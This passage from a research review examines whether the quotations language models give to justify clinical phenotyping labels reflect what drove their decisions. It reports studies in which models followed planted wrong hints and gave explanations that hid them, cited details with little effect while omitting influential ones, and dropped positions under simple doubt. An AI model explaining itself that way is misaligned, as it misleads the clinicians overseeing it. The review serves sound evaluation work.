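This is 5% when m is about 1%, so the clinicians can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. It puts the upper 95% limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after no events in n cases. But a 1% miss rate among 9,500 patients would mean 95 missed cases and a sensitivity of 475 ÷ (475 + 95), or 83%.

Larger samples give better assurance, at a price. The last column uses the average of 30 minutes per chart that Thompson and colleagues cite.

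| Negatives reviewed, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed cases | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 285 | 63% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 95 | 83% | 150 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 48 | 91% | 300 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 24 | 95% | 600 |

Finding even one missed case among 300 would change the result considerably. It would suggest about 32 missed cases in total, for a sensitivity of 94%, but the upper limit would rise to about 150 missed cases, for a sensitivity of 76%.

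The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. They shouldn't rely on the system's search to find the relevant notes, because they would then miss the same passages the system missed.

Reviewers can find errors faster by starting with patients labeled negative who have a relevant diagnosis code, drug or test result. This helps correct the labels and improve the search, but it barely reduces uncertainty about the other patients. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 negatives had such a sign and clinicians reviewed them all. Even if a random sample of 300 from the other 9,000 contained no missed cases, there could still be about 90 among the 9,000.

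## How can one test whether a quotation reflects what drove the model?

No record exists of what drove a model's decision. A language model turns a note into a label through billions of calculations, none of which is marked as a reason, and it generates the quotation through the same process. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes behind their outputs, so asking for reasons is unlikely to produce a report of those processes.

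Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, but these are hard to translate into reasons. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts in which another model did something unexpected, and to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Tools that read the other model's activations didn't improve the predictions. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for complex ones. To check the predictions, the researchers made each edit, sampled 30 new responses and counted how often the behaviour occurred. Most tests of quotations similarly involve changing the note and checking whether the model's decision changes.

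### Two deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for quoted evidence. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original decision. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full note) − p(note without the quotation)

sufficiency = p(full note) − p(quotation alone)

High comprehensiveness is better, because the model's confidence should fall when a quotation it relied on is removed. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, since confidence should change little when the model is given only the quotation. The name is confusing because a low "sufficiency" means that the quotation is sufficient. Some later work reverses the sign, so it helps to check the formula before comparing papers.

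The invented birth note from earlier reads "Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL. Hx of PPH with first delivery. Methergine given." Suppose the threshold for haemorrhage is 500 mL, and the model answers "yes" and quotes "EBL 700 mL". The probabilities below are also invented.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.92 | |
| Note without "EBL 700 mL" | 0.88 | Comprehensiveness = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 |
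| "EBL 700 mL" alone | 0.90 | Sufficiency = 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |

The sufficiency is excellent and the comprehensiveness is poor. The blood loss is enough for a "yes", but the model hardly needs it.

Both scores need a baseline, because deleting any text can change a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored randomly ranked words. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. Words chosen by LIME, which estimates each word's importance by altering the input many times, scored 0.187 and 0.093. Words chosen by the model's attention weights scored 0.129 and 0.097, making them clearly less faithful than LIME's on comprehensiveness and slightly less faithful on sufficiency. Yet they were more plausible, in that they agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence.

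Small differences are also hard to measure. Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so researchers have to run the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against relying on single runs, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input. With 30 runs of each version of the birth note, the 95% margin of error on a difference of 0.04 would be about ±0.15. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small would require nearly 900 runs of each version.

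### When the rest of the note gives the same answer

Even a precisely measured 0.04 is ambiguous. The model may not have used the quotation, or it may have used it while other words in the note pointed to the same answer. More deletions can sometimes separate the two. Here are two hypothetical models with identical scores on the original tests:

| Text given to the model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
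| Full note | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Without "EBL 700 mL" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "EBL 700 mL" alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without "EBL 700 mL" or "Methergine given" | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| An empty note | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Model A outputs "yes" for almost any input, so its good sufficiency score is uninformative. For Model B, either the blood loss or the drug is enough to produce a "yes." But the table can't show which clue Model B relied on when both were present. It might have used only the drug, even though the blood loss would have been enough by itself.

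*ContextCite* (2024) describes the same difficulty for answers based on several sources. If each source is enough on its own to produce the answer, only removing all of them has an effect. The method removes many random combinations of sentences and fits a simple model to the results, so it takes 32 times as much computation as producing the original answer.

Deletion tests are especially difficult on clinical notes because the notes repeat so much. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* analysed about a million notes from one academic medical centre and found that median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, most of the text in doctors' progress notes was duplicated. A deletion test therefore has to remove every copy of a quotation, and a text search will miss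 reworded copies such as "lost 700cc".

Redundancy can also make good evidence look worthless. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletion tests to improve the citations of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model proposed up to ten sets of sentences for each statement it had written, and software kept the set with the highest value of

log p(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log p(statement, given everything else).

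Choosing citations by their effect on the model also improved how well the cited sentences supported the statements. Average citation F1, based on GPT-4o's judgments of support, rose from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the selected citations and then selecting again raised it to 79.1. But on the birth note, "EBL 700 mL" would score only log 0.90 − log 0.88 ≈ 0.02, although an obstetrician would probably choose that passage.

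### Redacted notes are unlike real notes

Deletion can also produce text unlike anything the model normally receives, so a change in the model's answer may be a reaction to the damaged text. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that this is a problem for creating explanations as well as for testing them.

How much this matters depends on what the researchers delete. The birth note still looks like a real note without its blood loss, since busy clinicians often leave blood loss out. "EBL 700 mL" alone doesn't look like a note and doesn't mention a birth, so the sufficiency score is the more doubtful of the two here.

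Deletion can also change what the remaining words mean. *ContextCite* gives the example of a pronoun that refers to a different person once the sentence before it is deleted. If a clinical note says "Mother had colon cancer. Diagnosed at 52," deleting the first sentence would make the diagnosis appear to be the patient's.

One response is to retrain the model on inputs with text removed, so that gaps become familiar. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues study this approach in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. But a hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model, and the retrained model would not be the one that made the decision.

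### Changing a value instead of deleting it

The earlier variant of the birth note, with "EBL 200 mL" in place of "EBL 700 mL", keeps the text realistic, but the volume now suggests no haemorrhage while the drug still suggests one. If the answer is still "yes", the quotation was a misleading explanation. If the answer changes to "no", the model does take account of the volume. This does not prove that the original "yes" depended on the 700 mL, because a low volume, unlike a missing one, is evidence against haemorrhage.

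*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used replacement on a large scale, outside medicine. In one task, models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named the three client details that had influenced them most. The researchers then replaced each of the 18 details with a very different value and counted how often the choice of adviser changed. They also kept each detail while hiding the other 17 and counted how often the choice stayed the same. In a second task, models gave risk scores to 100 prompts with three or four risky passages each, and the researchers deleted passages instead of replacing them.

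They tested eight set-ups: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The correlations below compare the order in which a model listed its three factors with the factors' measured influence. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Average over the eight set-ups | Choosing an adviser | Scoring risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the effect of changing or deleting a factor | 0.349 | 0.431 |
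| Correlation with the effect of keeping only that factor | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses that left out a stronger factor (changing or deleting) | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses that left out a stronger factor (keeping only) | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A "stronger" factor here is one that scored higher than the weakest of the three the model named. The explanations were informative, but in more than half of the adviser decisions the model left out a stronger factor. The risk task was easier in this respect, because each prompt had at most one passage that the model could leave out.

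More reasoning improved the choice of the three factors but didn't consistently improve their order. With GPT-5.4, the share of adviser decisions that left out a stronger factor on the "keeping only" test fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at high effort.

The results also depended on how the input was changed. On the adviser task, replacing the top-listed detail changed the decision 61.5% of the time for two of the Claude models, while marking it as unknown changed the decision 53.1% of the time. With both methods, the effect declined by a similar amount from the first factor to the third. This suggests that deletion tests are more reliable for ranking passages than for measuring how much one passage matters. For phenotyping, it would make sense to test the unquoted passages as well, because a quotation with a modest effect looks like a much worse explanation if an unquoted passage,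 such as "Methergine given", has a large one.

### Asking the model to redact its own evidence

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran a deletion test that did not require probabilities. They asked a model to classify a text, then to replace the most important words with a redaction mark so that nobody could determine the answer. The model then classified the redacted text in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones. The explanation passed if the model answered "unknown".

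Without the "unknown" option, the model would have to guess "yes" or "no". For the birth note, it would have to redact the blood loss and probably the drug too. If it redacted only the blood loss and still answered "yes" in the new session, its redaction would have missed something.

The researchers also tried two other kinds of explanation. For a word list, the model named the important words and software redacted them. For a counterfactual, the model edited the text to reverse the classification, and it passed if its answer changed accordingly when it was given the edited version. The researchers tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on film reviews, two sets of reading questions, and pairs of texts where one might imply the other.

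The results varied by task, model and type of explanation. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were consistently faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists did well only on the text pairs and the simpler reading questions. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B. These models are old, so the rankings have little value now, but the variation is a reason to test each phenotype separately.

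A model can pass this test without showing which words drove its answer. It would pass by redacting the whole note, for example, although Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen. In one of their examples, Llama 2 had to make a negative film review positive with as few edits as possible, and it rewrote nearly the whole review. The new version was positive, so it counted as faithful, but it hardly shows which words had made the original negative.

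They also argue that the redaction marks didn't distort the results, because redactions by the model and by software gave similar scores. That isn't very convincing, since both versions contained the same marks and could have suffered from the same distortion.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure whether a model is consistent with itself. A model may use one process to decide and another to explain, and the two can agree even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its decision. The tests are still useful for phenotyping, because a failed check identifies a quotation that doesn't predict the model's behaviour.

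### Planting a cause

All of these tests require researchers to work out what influenced the model. They can avoid this by adding an influence themselves. For example, they could take a note that records 300 mL of blood loss, which the model labels "no", and add "Patient's sister thinks this was a haemorrhage". If the label changes to "yes", the added sentence caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the sister's opinion. If the model quotes "Methergine given" instead, its explanation leaves out the cause.

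Anthropic ran this kind of test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They used six kinds of hint and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints.

A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence that its explanation is unfaithful than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that models mention hints much more often when they have room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. If a phenotyping prompt allows only one short quotation, a model might omit the sister's opinion simply for lack of space. Planted hints also test only the influences that someone thought to plant.

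Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, planted false evidence instead of a false hint. They define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause it. They looked for citations that a model adds afterwards to fit an answer it already has. They gave real questions and Wikipedia passages to Command R+, a model built to answer from supplied documents, then copied a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked the same question again.

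When the same statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have read the answer in the right document and then cited another that contained the same words. Relevant documents with the answer added may even have looked like reasonable sources.

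A hospital could run a similar test by copying "EBL 700 mL" into a note about the baby's feeding. A model that quoted the blood loss from that note would be matching words without regard to where they appeared.

### Generating other notes that fit the explanation

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, avoid both fragments and planted hints. Their test works on free-text rationales as well as quotations:

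1. The model performs the task on the original input.
2. It explains its output.
3. It writes alternative inputs that fit the explanation.
4. It performs the original task on each alternative.
5. Software compares the new outputs with the original one.

The explanation is sufficient if the outputs match, because knowing the explanation is then as good as knowing the whole input. For an input x, an output y and an explanation e, the condition is

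p(y | x) = average of p(y | x′) over the inputs x′ that fit e.

The researchers call this self-consistent sufficiency, because the model itself determines which alternatives are likely. Their score, SCSuff, uses information theory to measure how closely the outputs match.

They also prove that if the model's output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, whether the explanation is sufficient depends on the chosen distribution of alternative inputs.

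The rule from the haemorrhage study shows why. It counts a loss of 700 mL as a haemorrhage after a vaginal birth but not after a caesarean. Suppose a model follows this rule and explains a "yes" with "EBL 700 mL". At that blood loss, its probability of answering "yes" is 0.92 for a vaginal birth and 0.05 for a caesarean. At a birth centre that performs no caesareans, the average probability over notes with this blood loss is 0.92, the same as for the original note, so the explanation is sufficient. At a hospital where 30% of such notes describe caesareans, the average is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.66, and the explanation is insufficient because it leaves out the type of delivery. Since the result differs even though the model and the quotation are the same, a published sufficiency score means little unless the paper states which inputs it covers.

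The test is easier to pass when the model writes the alternatives. A model that treats every birth as vaginal will write only notes about vaginal births, so its incomplete explanation will look sufficient. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. They also report that SCSuff agreed with planted-hint tests where both applied, and that the model's internal activations could predict which explanations would score very high or very low. Software might eventually use those activations to flag poor explanations without generating alternatives.

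For phenotyping, researchers would have to remove the label from the explanation before step 3. If a rationale includes the words "the patient had a postpartum haemorrhage", the model will probably write alternative notes that say so too, and will answer "yes" to all of them whatever drove the first decision. Quoting "PPH" causes the same problem, but a quotation such as "EBL 700 mL" doesn't.

### Do better models explain themselves better?

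Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between SCSuff and a model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its output. An earlier abstract of the work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. If this holds for clinical notes, a hospital can't assume that a model that labels more accurately will give more complete reasons.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found, by contrast, that larger models were more often able to reverse their own decision by editing the text, and that their edits fell more often on the evidence that people had marked. Both results can be right, because reversing a decision takes only one effective change, whereas a sufficient explanation has to include everything that mattered. A larger model may also be better at writing text that clearly belongs to the other class. In the same study, one way of prompting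 for a rationale made the edits smaller and more like human ones, but less likely to change the model's decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do when the input changes. Across 7,000 altered inputs and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, explanations improved predictions by 11% to 37% on a normalised scale. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contain some useful information specific to that model's behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a clinician could not tell from a single quotation whether it was misleading too.

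## What have faithfulness tests found in medical tasks?

Most faithfulness tests in medicine use exam questions instead of patients' notes, because the questions are public and each has one accepted answer. The usual source is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Many describe an imaginary patient and ask for a diagnosis or the best treatment. In these tests, models often explain their answers by citing details that have little measurable effect on those answers, and they sometimes leave out the detail that has the largest effect.

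### Comparing what a model cites with what changes its answer

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) defined faithfulness in terms of concepts, which are the separate facts in a question, such as the patient's age or blood pressure. They calculated two numbers for each concept.

The causal effect measures how much the model's answers change when someone edits the concept and leaves the rest of the question alone. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and Q(y) is its probability after the edit, then

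causal effect = sum over all answers y of Q(y) × ln(Q(y) ÷ P(y)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit doesn't change the model's answer probabilities. Suppose a model chooses the first of two options 90% of the time, and removing a concept lowers that to 60%. The causal effect is then 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.31. A fall to 77% would give an effect of only 0.07.

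The other number is the citation rate, the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between its concepts' causal effects and their citation rates. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects, while a negative score means they tend to cite those with smaller effects.

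The researchers applied this method to 30 MedQA questions about imaginary patients. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, wrote versions with one concept removed, and judged which concepts each explanation cited. The researchers chose to remove clinical facts rather than change them because it is hard to say how a small change in a test result should affect the answer. Each model answered every version 50 times.

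GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o scored 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The explanations therefore contained some information about what drove the answers, but we can't rank the models because the intervals overlap too much.

One question shows how an explanation can mislead. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with a low pulse and low blood pressure. At the hospital she is "alert and oriented", says she is fat, and refuses intravenous fluid and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, in-patient psychiatric therapy, antidepressants and appetite stimulants.

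| Concept | Claude: causal effect | Claude: citation rate | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other concept in the question, but Claude never mentioned it. Its explanations nearly always cited the vital signs and the refusal of treatment, which affected its answers much less. Claude's score for the question was −0.27. The sentence describing the patient as alert also describes her as anorexic, so if GPT-4o deleted both descriptions, some of the effect came from losing the diagnosis.

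GPT-4o scored 0.13 on the same question, but none of the three concepts had much effect on its answers, so there was little for an explanation to get right. The score is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the effects. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a later study that used the same score, points out that the score can therefore be high when it should be low. If three concepts had effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and explanations cited them 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the explanations presented three nearly irrelevant concepts as important.

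Matton and colleagues also tested questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". The men's wealth had a causal effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. Something similar could happen in phenotyping if a model were quicker to infer opioid misuse in patients from a particular group. Its explanation would probably quote a clinical fact and leave out the patient's background.

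### Removing one passage at a time

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a test closer to checking a quotation. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 MedQA questions in up to five reasoning steps, and had to support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. The answer changed after 10% of the removals for GPT-5, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini.

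The roughly nine in ten quotations whose removal left the answer unchanged may still have influenced it, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the paper's example, a baby has repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. One removal deleted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still gave "his bacterial infections" as the reason he had been in hospital, and the silver hair and blood cells were still there too. A model that had used all three clues could easily give the same answer without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on the influence of the steps.

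They also argue that the explanations were often unfaithful because removing a quotation corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones. For GPT-5, a removal corrected a wrong answer 31% of the time and spoiled a right one 5% of the time. This argument is unconvincing because a quotation whose removal corrects a wrong answer was probably contributing to that answer, which is what a faithful explanation of an error should show. The 31% also comes from only eight questions, since GPT-5 answered the other 92 correctly.

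Removing several passages together gives different results. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict how young people's diabetes would develop, for example whether they would have high blood pressure at 24 months, and required it to cite the values in the patient's record that it relied on. They tested 110 predictions by hiding the cited values and running the model again.

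Hiding a single cited value changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10 only 8% of the time in type 2 diabetes and 5% of the time in type 1. But hiding the ten values that the model ranked as most important changed it by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random. A test that hid the cited values one at a time would therefore have missed most of their influence.

The model also gave nearly the same prediction when it received only the cited values, with an average difference of 0.05. This is less impressive because the model cited about 28 values per prediction. Most of the evidence was coded data, such as laboratory results, so the study shows little about quotations from notes.

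Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma, to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the concepts behind each answer. Removing a named concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, but the study did not compare this with removing random concepts. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones, which the researchers call a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add a respectable justification.

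A simpler explanation is that a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers, so they change more easily whatever the researchers remove. When Bolla and colleagues asked each model the same unedited questions ten times, OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model, gave consistent answers only 73% of the time. Removing a concept changed 28% of its answers, about what one would expect from asking the same question again. MedGemma's answers were 96% consistent and changed after 23% of removals, so the edits probably caused most of those changes.

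### Adding a wrong hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added a hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is B". Every hint in the table below pointed to a wrong option.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that matched the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

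Most of the answers changed when only the hint was added, so overlapping clues can't explain this result. An explanation that cites only symptoms for the new answer leaves out the main cause, which is the hint.

The test still has limits. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and models mention hints more often when they can write more. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before they write the visible answer, and may have mentioned the hint in that reasoning, which a clinician who sees only the explanation could not check.

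When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, Claude followed it every time and never mentioned it. Claude may have mentioned hints mainly when they conflicted with the rest of the question.

A less direct influence had little effect on the models' answers. In another experiment, the prompt began with three worked examples whose right answer was always option B. When the right answer to the actual question was a different option, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but that is not a sign of unfaithfulness, because the pattern had almost no influence on the answers.

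Patients' notes also contain hints. A referral letter may guess at a diagnosis, or a problem list may repeat one that a doctor has since ruled out. Unlike the exam hints, these can be legitimate evidence, so a model may be right to use them. But if the model labels a patient with opioid use disorder because of an old problem list and then quotes only "Suboxone", a clinician might accept the drug as evidence and never learn that the model relied on an outdated entry.

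*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* tested whether models change their position when questioned. It used MIMIC-III, a database of records from intensive care patients in Boston. The researchers gave models predictions of whether patients would die in hospital, had them explain the predictions and indicate whether they agreed, then sent simple messages expressing doubt. Models trained to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained for extended reasoning did so less often, but still too easily.

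This experiment measures stability, which is different from faithfulness. A model might explain its decision accurately and then change it to agree with the user, or keep defending a false explanation when questioned. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check a phenotype label, because the model may reverse its answer only because it was questioned. The pilot also reports that the models relied heavily on the predictions they were given, even though those could be wrong.

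### Do better prompts or better models help?

McMillan and colleagues tried to find out what makes explanations more faithful. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 on 20 MedQA questions, using the correlation score from Matton and colleagues and 25 responses to each version of a question. They compared four ways of asking for an explanation, each with worked examples in the prompt:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
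|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step, then answer | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
| Answer first, then explain | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.418 |
| Write the reasoning, then choose an answer in a separate step | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.201 |
| Ask for the hidden facts it needs, then answer | 0.175 | 0.120 | 0.253 |

In the last version, the researchers replaced the key facts in the question with placeholders. The model chose which ones to reveal and answered without seeing the rest, so the hidden facts couldn't influence its answer. This didn't clearly improve the scores, and Llama 3 70B's accuracy was 61%, compared with 74% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

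McMillan and colleagues' data are too noisy to support their conclusion that prompt wording substantially affects faithfulness. Across all the prompts they tried, including versions with no examples and with ten, 16 of the 18 confidence intervals include zero. The direction of the effect also differed between models, with explaining after answering scoring lowest for GPT-4.1-mini and highest for the smaller Llama model. A hospital therefore can't use these results to decide whether to ask for a quotation before or after the label.

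The study also reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the score from 0.084 to 0.217 for the larger Llama model and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the smaller one. The intervals for these scores overlap too. The researchers suspect that tuned models may score better partly because they write clearer explanations, which are easier for another model to judge.

Several of these studies report that more accurate models or answers are less faithful. GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score on medical questions in Matton and colleagues' experiment. In McMillan and colleagues' test without examples, the smallest model was the least accurate and had the highest faithfulness score, but with three examples the most accurate model scored highest. The tests may partly cause this pattern. When a test removes a clue, a stronger model can often work out the answer from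 the remaining ones, so the removal has little effect. The correlation then depends on tiny differences that are mostly noise, which tends to pull it toward zero. None of these results is a good reason to choose a less accurate model.

### Quotations from other kinds of text

Quoted evidence has done better in tests outside patient care. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) asked four small open models to classify texts and then pick out the words that supported the answer. The researchers hid those words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They did the same with words chosen by people and by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a model's output back through its calculations to score each word of the input. The three sets of words were about equally faithful.

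This is encouraging, but the people who chose words knew nothing about how the models worked. If their choices predicted the models' behaviour as well as the models' own choices did, the models may simply have been good at finding the words that matter for the task, without any special access to how they made their decisions. Quotations chosen this way may be enough when the model and a human reader rely on the same evidence. They are least helpful when the model has used a shortcut that no reader would expect.

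One of the tasks was to classify film reviews with an average of 18 tokens, which leaves little room for overlapping clues. The other task was much more like phenotyping: the models received a news article and the definition of a sign of forced labour, such as physical and sexual violence, and had to say whether the article contained evidence of it. The words they chose agreed less well with people's on this task, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 to 0.44, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 on English film reviews for three of the four models. Brandl and Eberle also requested words only when the model's answer was correct, so the study contains no explanations of mistakes, which a reviewer most needs to understand.

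In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested quotations from much newer models. GPT-5.6-terra and deepseek-v4-flash read the protocols of 250 clinical trials, predicted whether each trial would finish or stop early, and supported each prediction with up to five quotations. Deleting the quoted passages changed GPT-5.6-terra's prediction only 1.2 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. The ratio for deepseek-v4-flash was 1.4, and for 37% of the protocols its prediction didn't change at all. When the task was to estimate how many people a trial would enrol, the ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. Shen also couldn't find 16% to 19% of the quotations in the protocols.

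The protocols may not have contained much good evidence about which trials would finish, in which case a quotation from them could hardly be decisive. The two models were right only 63% and 61% of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Shen ran the same tests on a simple statistical model whose weights show what determines its predictions. Deleting the passages behind its five largest weights changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages, and moved it in the expected direction for 79% of protocols, compared with 68% to 74% for the language models across the two tasks. On the enrolment task, the simple model's ratio of change from targeted deletions to change from random ones was no better than the language models'. An explanation known to be correct can therefore get a mediocre score, so a low score does not prove that a language model's quotation is unfaithful.

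### How far exam questions resemble phenotyping

Answering an exam question and phenotyping a patient both require a model to read a description and connect findings to a condition, but the tasks differ enough that the MedQA percentages shouldn't be applied to clinical notes.

| | Exam question | Phenotyping from notes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One edited paragraph | Often many notes, with abbreviations and repeated text |
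| Details | Mostly chosen to point towards or away from an answer | Mostly irrelevant to the phenotype |
| Diagnosis | Usually left for the reader to infer | Often named, sometimes wrongly or as past history |
| Decision | Best of four or five options | Present, absent or not mentioned |
| Standard | One accepted answer | A written definition that can differ between hospitals |

Some of these differences should make phenotyping explanations more faithful. If a note contains "postpartum haemorrhage, EBL 1,500 mL" and the model quotes it, the quoted text probably influenced the label. Exam questions are also public, so a model may have memorized the answers in training, in which case deleting a clue would have little effect. This is much less likely with private hospital notes.

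Faithful explanations are also harder to give or recognise for clinical notes than for MedQA questions. A long record contains more text that could influence the answer without being quoted. Because notes repeat so much, removing one quotation would probably change even fewer answers than it did on MedQA.

No published study appears to have run a deletion test on the quotations that language models, including the strongest of late 2026, take from patients' notes to justify their own phenotyping decisions. The closest studies each differ from such a test in some way. The diabetes predictions came from real patients but cited mostly coded values, and Shen's models quoted long documents that were not about patients. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applies deletion scores to explanations of diagnosis codes, a related task. Li and colleagues report a "faithfulness"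 score for quotations from real notes, but its first stage only checks whether the quotations exist in the notes.

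## Does a quotation need to be faithful if a clinician can check it?

Suppose a model labels the invented birth note as a haemorrhage and quotes "Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL." The quotation is in the note, and the blood loss meets the 500 mL definition, but the model based its label on "Methergine given." A clinician who reads the quotation has good reason to accept the label. Researchers disagree about whether this mismatch is a problem.

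They disagree partly because an explanation can be a justification, which gives reasons to believe that the label is right, or a causal explanation, which identifies what made the model produce it. This quotation is a good justification but a bad causal explanation.

### The case for ignoring faithfulness

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the model's answer. For a single decision, they consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant". In one of their examples, a program reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Anyone can confirm the answer by following the path, however the program found it. People also often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still be good.

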